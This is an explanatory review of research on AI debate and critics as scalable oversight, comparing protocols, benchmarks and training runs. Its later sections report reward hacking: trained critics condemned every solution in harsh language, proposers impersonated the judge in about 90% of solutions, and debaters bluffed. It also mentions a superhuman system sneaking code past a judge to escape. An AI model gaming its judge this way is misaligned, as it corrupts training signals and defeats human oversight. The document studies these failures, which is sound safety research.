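Judges may have failed to notice a wrong consultant partly because strong models tend to be wrong about difficult questions. Kenton and colleagues offer this explanation for their finding that judges were worse at rejecting wrong answers the consultant had chosen than wrong answers the researchers had assigned to it. A weaker judge will often find the same questions difficult. In open debate, the judge still does better on them because the opponent has to argue for an answer that its own model would have rejected.

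The first version of these results contained an error. Roger commented that weak judges would have been more accurate if they had just trusted the consultant, which led the team to check its code. The code had picked out the open consultancies using the answer the judge's model would have chosen instead of the consultant's. Kenton and colleagues published corrected plots on 11 July 2024, in which open consultancy is more accurate than before. With weak judges, it roughly matches the consultant model's own accuracy and does better than open debate.

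### Measuring the advantage of telling the truth

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argued in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that experiments like these measure the wrong thing, because they compare protocols by the judge's accuracy, a measure that doesn't generalise beyond debate. Their main example is a protocol they call OpenTrust, in which a model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer to more than 90% of a sample of school mathematics problems, so OpenTrust would score higher on accuracy than most protocols that use a weak judge, even though it involves no oversight.

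They also object that the usual baselines, the unaided judge and randomly assigned consultancy, are too weak. They accept that a win over consultancy is worth knowing about, but argue that it doesn't help anyone find the best protocol.

Their alternative is the agent score difference, or ASD, which measures how much better a model does by arguing for the truth:

ASD = log p_T − log p_F

Here p_T is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after the model argues for it, and p_F is the probability the judge gives to the false answer after the model argues for that one. The two numbers come from separate runs, so they needn't add up to 1. If the judge believes a truthful model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the ASD is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1, so the ASD is zero and the model gains nothing by being honest.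 Likewise, a judge who believes right and wrong consultants equally often gives them no reason to be right, even if the judge's accuracy is high.

When two copies of a model debate simultaneously, the judge sees the same exchange whichever copy is being scored, so p_F equals 1 − p_T and a higher ASD always means a more accurate judge. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues say that this does not hold for consultancy, and that the comparison in earlier experiments is therefore incorrect.

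That criticism goes too far. To avoid infinite values, the paper calculates ASD with a different scoring rule, and its formula for ASD simplifies to 2(p_T − p_F). When the experimenters assign sides at random, the average probability that a judge gives to the correct answer is 0.5 + (p_T − p_F)/2 in both debate and consultancy. ASD and this average probability therefore always rank the two protocols in the same order. The paper's objection is much stronger against open consultancy, where accuracy depends on how often today's models choose to be honest.

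The demonstration used 100 problems from GSM8K, each with a plausible wrong solution written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, saw the whole problem. The debaters and consultants were stronger models, some of which also had a calculator. The calculator creates an unusual kind of capability gap, since it gives the debaters an ability but no extra facts about the problem.

On a scale from −2 to 2, the four versions of debate they tried had an ASD between 1.37 and 1.42, compared with 1.24 for the judge alone. By the formula above, the judge gave the correct answer an average probability of about 81% alone and 84% to 86% after a debate. The gain favours debate but is small, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe the experiment as only a demonstration. As on QuALITY, honesty had a larger advantage when the debaters were more persuasive, and extra turns made no significant difference.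 Sudhir and colleagues note that, under the original theory, extra turns should help only on harder problems than these.

Consultancy did far worse, with an ASD between 0.28 and 0.37. The researchers also tested a protocol called Propaganda, in which the judge reads one argument for one answer and can't ask questions. It scored 1.23, about the same as no help at all. They infer that talking with the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate. But the instructions also differed. They told consultants that it didn't matter whether their arguments were correct, and didn't tell this to the models that wrote a single argument. Whatever the cause, a baseline this far below an unaided judge is easy to beat, so debate's consistent wins over consultancy are weak evidence of whether it helps a judge who can already see the question.

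Like the experiments it criticises, the benchmark relies on instructing current models to imitate a dishonest system. It also reports averages, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that future work also examine the worst cases. A superhuman system might need to get only one piece of vulnerable code past its judge for a copy of itself to escape.

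## When a critic helps a weaker judge who sees everything

Valentine had wanted to see a much stronger model debate before a weaker judge who could see everything. Elasky and colleagues published a test close to this in May 2026, using five pairs of models. In each pair, the stronger model argued and the weaker one judged.

### A critic that is free to agree

One copy of the stronger model, the proposer, works out its own answer. Another copy, the critic, reads the answer and says whether it agrees. The two then write two rounds of arguments, and the judge decides whether the answer is correct. The critic never has to attack an answer it believes is correct. Under the instructions for the programming tasks, both sides win if the answer is right and the critic says so.

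The main comparison is open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer and no critic replies. Elasky and colleagues also ran shorter versions, including one where the judge sees the proposed answer without any arguments and one where it sees the answer and the critic's opening statement.

The tasks were 976 problems from programming contests and the 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. A program is correct if it passes hidden tests, and a puzzle solution is correct if it matches the official grid exactly. The judge sees the whole problem and the proposed answer, and the debaters have no extra material.

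Most of the proposers' answers were right, so a judge could reach a respectable accuracy by approving everything. Elasky and colleagues therefore scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones. For right answers, precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall is the share of right answers that the judge accepts. The two combine into

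F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A second F1, calculated the same way, measures how well the judge rejects wrong answers, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right. A judge who accepts all of them is 60% accurate, but its F1 is 0.75 for right answers and zero for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.375. A judge who accepts 50 of the right answers and rejects 30 of the 40 wrong ones is 80% accurate and has a macro-F1 of about 0.79.

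Macro-F1 gives lower scores to judges whose random guesses lean heavily one way. If half the answers are right, a judge who guesses at random scores 0.50 by accepting half of them and about 0.40 by accepting nine in ten. Consultancy makes judges accept more answers, so it could score lower for that reason alone. The team later checked this for one programming pair and found that random guessing at the two judges' actual acceptance rates would produce a difference of about one point. Ordinary accuracy also rose by 8 to 11 percentage points in the three pairs where macro-F1 rose.

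### Three gains and two failures

The table shows how many problems each model solved alone, how much debate improved on open consultancy, and how often the judge did its own checking. The last column covers only correct verdicts.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Gain in macro-F1, in points | Judge did its own checking (consultancy, debate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 74%, 65% | 14.0, or 7.3 with a simpler prompt | 99%, 98% |
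| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | ARC-AGI-2 | 63%, 13% | 14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | 61%, 29% | 15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 68%, 59% | 1.4 (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65%, 52% | −0.2 (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

In the last two pairs, the experiment could have missed a real gain of up to about 3 to 5 points. In the first three, adding the critic's opening statement also raised macro-F1 by 14 to 19 points for a judge who would otherwise have seen only the answer. This is a stronger result than that of Kenton and colleagues, who found at most a small benefit over the unaided judge when nothing was hidden.

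Debate improved on consultancy mainly because the judge rejected more wrong answers. On the 120 puzzles, Gemini 3 Flash accepted 22 wrong solutions after a consultancy and 10 after a debate, and it hardly ever rejected a correct one after either. If a developer used these verdicts as rewards, each wrong solution the judge accepted would reinforce the mistake in the model being trained.

In one programming problem, the task was to build a tree of n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The proposer's program rejected totals smaller than n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge worked through the sample inputs, found the outputs correct, and approved the program. When the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge derived it again and tried a case that neither debater had used. With three nodes the smallest total is 5, but the program would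 accept a request for 3. Like the reader of the false proof that 2 = 1, the judge could confirm the mistake once someone had pointed to the right line.

Replies between the debaters added nothing measurable. In the three successful pairs, the judge gave the same verdict with and without them in 94% to 99% of cases. Elasky and colleagues conclude that one independent critique provides most of the benefit with fewer speeches, though they did not test whether the later speeches would be useful in training.

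The extra text doesn't explain the gain either, at least in programming. Given a second consultant with its own answer, Qwen3.5-35B judged no better than with one, and Qwen3-4B judged significantly worse.

### A better critic and a judge who checks

Elasky and colleagues explain the split between the pairs with two conditions. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the answer. The judge must also test the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Both conditions held in the three successful pairs and failed in the other two.

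The first part concerns checking. A model can be better at checking answers than at producing them, and every stronger model in the study was. This did not help the gpt-oss pair, because the judge could already check answers about as well as the critic.

One of the gpt-oss judge's failures clearly illustrates the second part. A proposer's program printed 4 for an input of zero, when it should have printed 1. The critic identified the failing input but misreported what the program printed. The judge had all the material it needed to check the program, but it drew up a table of test cases that relied on a special rule for zero that the program didn't have, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

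A critic adds little for a judge who could have found the same mistakes. The best evidence for this comes from Elasky and colleagues, who gave the finished programming transcripts from Qwen3.5-122B to a judge of the same size as the debaters. Macro-F1 after consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.81, while after debate it stayed at about 0.84, so the advantage of debate shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3.

The judge's instructions also affected the size of the gain. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer and construct its own test, which sometimes led Qwen3.5-35B to invent bugs in correct programs. A simpler prompt improved its verdicts after consultancy and halved debate's advantage to 7.3 points, which the researchers treat as the more reliable estimate.

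Five pairs are very few to support a two-part rule, especially since the researchers derived the rule from those same pairs. Because both parts failed together, the comparison can't show whether a good critic would still help a careless judge. Claude Opus read the transcripts to measure how often judges checked claims, and no human checked its labels. Elasky and colleagues call the rule a hypothesis that fits their set of experiments.

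The experiment also leaves open what the judge contributes. In the successful pairs, judges who saw the critic scored within 3 points of the critic's own macro-F1, so a user who trusted the critic could have asked it directly. The judge is there in case the critic is dishonest, but the critic in this experiment had no reason to be dishonest.

### What mathematics added

The May paper left out mathematics because bad reasoning can still produce a correct final number. In one trial, the critic approved the crucial step of an argument without checking it, and the answer happened to be right. Scoring by the final answer would have counted this as good criticism.

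In June 2026 the team rewrote its report and added competition mathematics, using the three pairs that had done the programming tasks. It now reported gains over consultancy in five of eight combinations of pair and task. The gpt-oss pair, which had gained nothing in programming, was among the pairs that gained in mathematics. But the scores for the judge given only the answer affect how these gains should be interpreted.

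| Debaters and judge, mathematics | Answer alone | Open consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

All three judges did worse after hearing the proposer defend its answer than after reading the answer alone. With debate, gpt-oss-20B recovered from this drop but did no better than with the answer alone, and Qwen3-4B did worse than with the answer alone. Only Qwen3.5-35B did better with debate than in both of the other conditions. Even open consultancy can therefore be an easy baseline to beat, because hearing one side argue can leave a judge worse off than hearing no argument.

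The rewrite also puts more weight on the judge having a minimum level of ability. Below it, the judge summarises arguments instead of checking them, or makes elementary arithmetic mistakes when it tries to check. This must be an ability to check arguments, not simply to solve the problems, because Gemini 3 Flash solved an eighth of the puzzles and benefited greatly, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of the programming problems and didn't. The team says the minimum depends on the subject. Unless someone can measure it separately from the debate results, saying the judge was too weak whenever debate doesn't help risks being circular.

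The May paper presents the successful judges as verifiers, while the June version says that much of the benefit probably comes from the critic's better judgment, with the judge mostly accepting it without real scrutiny. With the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Some of that drop is unavoidable, since critics go wrong on harder problems, but a judge who really checked each claim should resist a mistaken critic better than this. A judge may be able to perform the steps of checking and still adopt whatever conclusion the critic suggested.

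### Varying the strength of judges and debaters

Five pairs can't show how the result changes as the gap widens. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had models of many different strengths serve as both debater and judge. They measured general ability by Elo ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. The thirteen models in the debates had ratings from 1103 to 1377. The researchers then calculated separate ratings for how well each model judged and how well it misled judges as a debater.

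On TruthfulQA's questions about popular misconceptions, QuALITY, and the PrOntoQA logic puzzles, judges with higher general ratings did better, and the strength of the debaters made no difference. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, neither the judge's strength nor the debaters' mattered much. Accuracy on most of the tasks depended on how good the judge was, and the gap between debaters and judge mattered only because a wider gap usually meant a weaker judge.

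Engels and colleagues expected the flat line for debaters because debate is adversarial, and they find it promising that judges did no worse against stronger debaters. Khan and colleagues' result on QuALITY is more encouraging, because better debaters made the judge more accurate. A better judge would also answer more of these questions correctly without any debate, so the rising line doesn't show that debate helped.

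The experiment only partly tests capability gaps, because the judges could not see the QuALITY stories or the BoolQ articles and so also faced an information gap. Each task had only 20 questions, so one question changes a judge's accuracy against a given debater by 5 percentage points.

Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines to estimate what would happen with larger gaps. They assumed that a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still, and that supervision has to succeed at every step. For a total gap of 400 rating points, they estimated the chance of success at 51.7% for debate and between 9% and 14% for three other oversight games, such as finding a backdoor hidden in a program. The debate figure is barely above chance, since a judge who tossed a coin would succeed 50% of the time in a debate and almost never in the other games.

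The strongest and weakest models were only 274 points apart, so the estimate for a 400-point gap also assumes that the lines stay straight beyond the data. Within the tested range, the experiment is reasonable evidence that a better judge helps more than a weaker opponent. It doesn't show whether a judge far weaker than the debaters would learn anything from them.

A later test suggests that some judges are too weak for debate to help them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of 100 questions about little-known developments in science and technology. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement before the debate and again afterwards. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%, which is about chance. Accuracy also fell for the other two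 small open models, though not significantly.

Ability did not fully explain the results. Claude Sonnet 4 started at 85%, the same as GPT-5.2, but dropped to 79%, a fall that narrowly missed statistical significance. The debaters in this test had to defend the statement they were given, so half of the arguments came from a capable model trying to make a false statement look true.

### Letting the experts settle it

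If a weak judge can't settle a disagreement between experts, the experts could try to resolve it themselves. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, using the same small Gemma model and GPT-4o-mini as judges. They paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking, to answer difficult multiple-choice questions, and kept 620 questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

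In the debate version, each model defended its first answer for five rounds. In the cooperative version, each listed the points on which they differed, said who had the stronger case on each, and could adopt the other's answer. The judge gave the final verdict in both. Averaged over 12 combinations of judge, pair and dataset, its accuracy was:

- 19.6% without help
- 49.2% after a debate
- 57.0% after reading two experts who had argued separately
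- 62.1% after the cooperative discussion

Debate did no better than picking one of the two answers at random, and worse than showing the judge both cases without any exchange. The cooperative format beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations. In a further comparison using the GPT-4o and Claude pair, the weakest judges gained 6.3 points from cooperating experts, while the two stronger groups of judges did about 3 to 4 points better with debate. Jiang and colleagues suggest that stronger judges can learn from opposing arguments that weaker judges can't follow.

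However, the weakest judges did best when they had almost nothing to decide. The experts reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini endorsed their agreed answer in 605 of 607. The 62.1% figure therefore mostly measures how often two models reach the right answer through discussion. Always accepting the stronger expert's first answer would have been right 64.6% of the time, although a real supervisor might not know which expert is stronger. Cooperation did much worse than this for the GPT-4o and Claude pair (56.5% against 64.4%) and slightly better for the other pair (67.6% against 64.9%).

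The researchers checked whether the imbalance between the experts explained their result. When they selected questions so that each expert started out right about half the time, cooperation still beat debate in 11 of 12 comparisons. Unlike Khan and colleagues, they did not pick the most persuasive of several drafts for their debaters, so these debates may have been weaker than they could have been.

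Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts are trying to find the truth, and say that debate and their own method are both vulnerable to models that aren't. They also describe "agreement traps", in which the expert who was right gives in. Opposition was supposed to protect against this, but a judge who endorses every agreement offers no protection. In the cooperative format, as with the critic who may agree, a weak judge benefits from a stronger model's honest opinion. That is useful if the model is honest, though fallible, but scalable oversight also has to cope with dishonest models.

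### Closer to the gap that matters

Jiang and colleagues call a lack of information a poor proxy for a lack of ability, and these experiments support that claim. The gpt-oss judge that invented a rule for zero had a kind of difficulty that hiding a story from a judge hardly ever causes. If people struggle to supervise superhuman systems because they can't follow the reasoning, a weaker judge that sees all the material models their position better than one that lacks information.

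In other ways the resemblance is weak. In each of Elasky and colleagues' five pairs, both models came from the same developer. A judge may find a related model's arguments unusually easy to follow, which would exaggerate the benefit of a critic. The two may also both miss mistakes that an unrelated model would catch. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which used a weaker model to judge a stronger one during training, acknowledges the same limitation. Its judge and the model under training had similar designs and training data, while people supervising a superhuman system might fail in quite different ways.

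The gaps are also mostly small. The judge, Qwen3.5-35B, could solve 65% of the programming problems on its own, and its debaters could solve 74%. The Gemini pair comes closer to what Valentine asked for, but even there the puzzle solutions can be checked against a few examples.

Programs can check the answers to all these tasks, and this easy checking helps the critic. A single input on which a program fails works much like a decisive quotation from a hidden story, because both are short and conclusive. There may be no such evidence against a flawed research plan. Elasky and colleagues hope that critics could break such questions into smaller claims that a judge can check, but they have not tested this.

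Even programmed checks can be wrong. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, another set of programming tasks, the same team found that judges appeared to accept 90% of wrong answers after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw the answer alone. The team traced much of this to faulty tests and ambiguous instructions, which an automated review found in 57% of the tasks. One task asked for a series of dates including both the first and last day, but its test was written for a series one date shorter. Debaters who correctly read the instructions persuaded the judge, and the official result counted all of them as mistaken.

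Elasky and colleagues recommend testing debate on a sample of similar problems with known answers before relying on it, to see whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. A hidden-text experiment doesn't test a particular judge's reasoning in this way. But the sample can only include problems that someone can already grade, and a judge that does well on those may still fail on problems that nobody can grade.

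## Training debaters, and whether the dishonest side plays at full strength

Nearly all the debaters described so far were language models following instructions or people with a few months' practice. But Irving and colleagues intended debate mainly for training models, and their theorem assumes optimal play. How models argue before such training may be a poor guide to how they would argue after it.

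### A liar who plays badly

The theory is about an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither debater could win more often by changing only its own strategy. The table gives an invented example. Each entry is the percentage of debates in which the judge picks the right answer.

| | Clumsy dishonest debater | Skilled dishonest debater |
|---|---|---|
| Plain honest debater | 85 | 55 |
| Skilled honest debater | 90 | 70 |

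Each debater does better by being skilled, whatever the other does, so at equilibrium both are skilled and the judge is right 70% of the time. An experimenter who prompts two untrained models might get a plain honest debater and a clumsy liar, measure 85%, and overestimate the judge's accuracy at equilibrium by 15 points. With a plain honest debater and a skilled liar, the experimenter would measure 55% and underestimate it by 15 points.

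Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, argue that experiments that only prompt the models and score the judge show how the models behave before training. Choosing the most persuasive of many drafts, as Khan and colleagues did, imitates some effects of training, but it can only find arguments the model already produces occasionally. Training changes the model gradually, so it can reach arguments the model would almost never have produced before. Khan and colleagues accordingly describe their own result, that more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, as only weak evidence about optimal play.

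Prompted models are probably weak liars, because their training in honesty often leads them to concede when their assigned answer is plainly false. Even a modest number of concessions can distort a result. Suppose the dishonest debater concedes in 25% of debates, and the judge is right in all of those and in 60% of the rest. The measured accuracy is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 70%, although the judge does only slightly better than chance when the dishonest debater doesn't concede.

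Hidden stories make outright concessions less likely, but a debater can also lose by arguing badly. The clearest evidence of this comes from Michael and colleagues' consultancies, where GPT-4 deceived judges much less often than people did. If GPT-4 had deceived them as often as people did, the judges' overall accuracy would have been about 67% instead of 80%. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training to be helpful and honest may partly explain this weakness.

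Their human debaters had no such training. The researchers also told all participants the right answer after each debate so they could learn from their mistakes and get closer to equilibrium play. Even these debaters may have missed dishonest strategies that would have worked, so the researchers concluded that finding such strategies may require AI debaters under much stronger pressure to win.

### Training on hidden stories

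*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes an early attempt to train debaters, using versions of Anthropic's Claude 2. They debated questions about QuALITY stories hidden from the judge, and each wrote one argument without seeing the other's. The training used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that receive a high reward. If the judge's raw scores for the two answers were s₁ and s₂, the reward was s₁ − s₂ for the first answer's argument and s₂ − s₁ for the second's. One model wrote both arguments, so it practised arguing for the wrong answer as often as for the right one.

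Bowman later summarised the result as a rise in judge accuracy from 73% to 78%, even as the dishonest debater became more effective. The numbers are right, but they don't show that training the debaters helped, because Radhakrishnan was training the judge at the same time, using the correct answers to 1,586 questions. Three successive versions of the judge scored 73.1%, 74.7% and 77.7% on 500 other questions, and each figure is an average over all the debaters, weak and strong.

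The rise therefore shows that a model can learn to judge debates better. A second model, trained on the same questions without any arguments, stayed at about 67%, so the judge was not just getting better at guessing. Radhakrishnan found no strong effect of the debaters' strength on the judge's accuracy. Accuracy did depend heavily on the difference in strength between the honest and dishonest debaters, though less so for the most trained judge.

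In initial experiments without judge training, the debaters learned stylistic habits that the judge favored. Training the judge alongside them solved this problem, but it requires knowing the correct answers. Radhakrishnan proposed a harder test: the judge would learn from several tasks with known answers, then stay fixed while the debaters trained on a new task.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael kept the judge fixed in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). Their judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had trained on human verdicts from earlier experiments. The standard version was overconfident and agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although consultants are right only half the time. The debater was Llama 3 8B, a small open model, which learned first from transcripts of human and GPT-4 debaters and then from debates against itself.

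In each of these practice debates, one side was the target of training. Whenever it was the target's turn to speak, the software generated two alternative speeches and continued the debate from both. After two turns this produced four endings, and the judge reported its confidence in the target's answer at each one. The score r of a speech was the average confidence over the endings that followed from it. The researchers then converted the scores of two alternative speeches into a target probability:

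P(first speech is better) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(r₁ − r₂)))

where γ, which they set to 7 for debate, controls how much a difference in scores matters. If the first speech leads to an average confidence of 0.7 and the second to 0.5, the target is about 80%, and training moves the model towards preferring the first speech to that degree. This is a variant of direct preference optimisation, a method that normally records only which of two outputs was better. The correct answers to the questions never enter the reward.

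The fully trained debater beat its starting version in 82.5% of debates. Judge accuracy in debates between copies of the debater rose by 4 percentage points on 433 questions, which is very unlikely to be chance (p < 10⁻⁶). Consultants trained in a similar way also became more convincing. They won the judge over about 50% of the time, up from 36%, but the judge became no more accurate.

Arnesen and colleagues used two further versions of consultancy to find out where the advantage of debate came from. Averaged over all stages of training, the judge's accuracy was:

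- 68% with one consultant
- 72% when the judge assessed a consultant for each answer separately and the researchers combined its verdicts
- 75% when the judge read both consultants side by side
- 77% with debate

The consultants in the third version never saw each other's arguments. Most of the 9-point advantage over a single consultant therefore came from the judge hearing a case for each answer, and at most about 2 points came from the debaters' replies. The researchers found little sign that refutation affected the judge's decisions.

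They did find evidence that training with an opponent produces better habits. The trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than its starting version, while the trained consultant quoted about 70% fewer and mostly repeated itself. Debaters that did well with the training judge also did well with GPT-4o, an untrained judge (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned the training judge's particular preferences.

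This is the best evidence, from experiments that hide the story from the judge, that the honest side keeps its advantage when both sides train. But the extra quotations also showed the judge more of the story, which may explain some of the 4 points. They would help much less if the judge could already read the story. The debater was also a small model with only two rounds of training, and Arnesen and colleagues warn that stronger models might find strategies that confuse the judge.

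### Letting strategies compete

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, improved the models' instructions and left the models unchanged. They began with 35 short prompts in seven styles, including logical argument, appeals to authority, emotional appeals and deception. The prompts competed in debates over hidden QuALITY stories. After each tournament, the researchers discarded the weaker half of each style and had a language model write variations on the rest. They repeated this for 20 generations. For one deliberately inept style, kept as a control, they discarded the stronger half instead.

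They compared two goals. Under the persuasion goal, a prompt did well if it won debates, whichever answer it defended. Under the truth goal, two prompts did well as a team if the judge chose correctly. Selecting for truth often gave higher accuracy on the practice questions, but selecting for persuasion usually carried over better to new ones. Persuasion did better in 10 of 12 combinations of model size and number of questions. There were only 3 to 100 practice questions, and the advantage was most consistent for the smallest model.

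In one run with 10 questions, prompts that won more debates also led to more accurate verdicts on new questions, with a correlation of 0.89. That figure includes all the styles, and the inept prompts, which did badly on both measures, probably inflate it. The wrong answers may also have been easier to reject than in earlier experiments, because Reedi and colleagues used the next option in the dataset's list instead of the most tempting one.

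The order in which the styles rose matters more for the question of equilibrium. In one run with 100 questions, logical argument led for most of the experiment, but deception overtook it in the last two generations. If the researchers had stopped after 15 generations, they would have seen logical argument winning. A lead in two generations of one run isn't much evidence. Each prompt also had to defend both right and wrong answers, so a deceptive style can also help the honest side. But Reedi and colleagues conclude that developers should not select for persuasion alone, because it can encourage deceptive strategies.

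### Training with nothing hidden

In 2026, researchers began to report training runs in which the judge saw the whole problem. As in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, a proposer chose its own answer and a critic responded, but in these runs the critic earned its reward when the judge rejected the solution. The main measure is how often the proposer's answers are correct, because a user of the trained model would normally see only its answer, not a debate.

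Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B on competition mathematics, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. In the longer version of their game, the critic spoke after the solution and again after the proposer's reply. For comparison, they trained one proposer without a critic, rewarded by the same judge, and another rewarded directly for correct answers. Over about 100 training steps, all three proposers became more accurate on new problems. The accuracy of the proposer trained through debate ended between that of the other two, as the researchers had expected.

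The judge, however, became much worse, and after about 50 steps of the longer game it increasingly rejected correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, whether or not it had found a mistake. It often agreed with the solution at first, then attacked it in the last speech, when the proposer could no longer answer. The same thing happened more slowly when the judge was as capable as the debaters. Wells and colleagues blame the rules, which always reward the critic for a rejection and give it the last word.

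The proposer could still improve even as the judge got worse because the training method compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that earn more reward than the average. For example, if the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of incorrect ones, it rejects most correct solutions, but a correct solution still earns four times as much reward on average as an incorrect one, so the proposer still learns to be correct.

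Wells and colleagues call these results "signs of life." Each condition had one training run, and the researchers had spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the prompts for the version without a critic. Qwen3-30B could also solve most of the problems already, which left little room for improvement.

### A critic against reward hacking

Google DeepMind published a larger study in August 2026, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), one model's judgment supplies the reward for training another. Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task well.

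The task was a private set of mathematics problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The team trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems. The model in training started slightly below that and soon overtook the judge. The team used the correct answers only to measure progress, except in one comparison run that rewarded the model directly for correct answers.

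In the baseline, the proposer wrote a solution and the judge assessed it. The debate version added a critic, which wrote a short critique before the judge decided. The team sampled the judge's verdict eight times. If six verdicts favoured the proposer, the proposer received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The same model played both proposer and critic, and could reason privately before writing.

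To detect reward hacking, the team tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between the judge's verdicts and the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right solutions the judge accepted, and TN is the number of wrong ones it rejected. FP is the number of wrong solutions it accepted, and FN is the number of right ones it rejected. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of 0. If 60 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 50 of those and rejects 30 of the 40 wrong ones, the MCC is 1,400/2,400, or about 0.58.

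In the baseline, the reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell. The proposer's accuracy on new problems rose at first and then declined. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text impersonating another participant, such as the judge. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial.

With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer. The proposer's accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and didn't collapse afterwards. The peaks were close together:

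| Training reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed 45% of the gap between the judge-only baseline and training on correct answers (2.1 of 4.7 points). The team cares more that accuracy didn't decline. When nobody knows the correct answers, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that is still working whenever they stop training.

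The comparison has weaknesses. The debate runs used a learning rate four times lower and spent about half of their training on the critic, so slower learning may have postponed some of the hacking. The team estimated a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledges that this is overconfident because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They also cannot explain why accuracy with debate levelled off below what training on correct answers achieved.

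A further experiment weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. This judge held up best when the proposer could answer the critique, less well with a critique alone, and worst with neither. With the normal judge, the proposer's reply had brought no benefit. The result is rare evidence that an exchange between debaters can help, since it added nothing in many experiments with untrained models. But the debates were unimpressive. The critic often bluffed about what the solution contained, and the proposer responded with accusations and emphatic formatting.

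### What happens to honesty during training

The Google DeepMind runs also suggest that the initial instructions matter little. The usual prompt told the critic to be an honest broker and to confirm correct solutions. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did later. Another prompt told it to present the strongest evidence against every solution. With both prompts, the critic ended up mixing real objections with nitpicking. An experiment that tested only the prompted critic, without training, would have found it more honest than it was after training on the reward.

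Training could also override an instruction to be dishonest. When the team told the proposer to give wrong answers, its accuracy started much lower but eventually reached a similar peak, apparently because it was easier to win by solving the problem than by defending a mistake. With the weakened judge, a critic told to mislead kept inventing errors throughout training and made the judge less accurate, although the proposer's accuracy improved about as much as it did with an ordinary critic. The team considers this a mild test, because a prompt is much easier to override than a dishonest aim a model has acquired in training.

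In a commentary on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen, Kenton and their team explain that the critic doesn't have to be honest, as long as the proposer still learns to give correct answers. They want the critic to argue against every solution as strongly as it can, because they plan to keep only the proposer's first answer.

But the critic in their runs also exploited the judge. When its critiques had no length limit, it soon won on almost every problem and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. The team prevented this by limiting critiques to 50 to 150 words, which may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle mistake. The team now expects debate training to produce judge hacking unless the rules restrain the players.

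### Signs that neither side can improve

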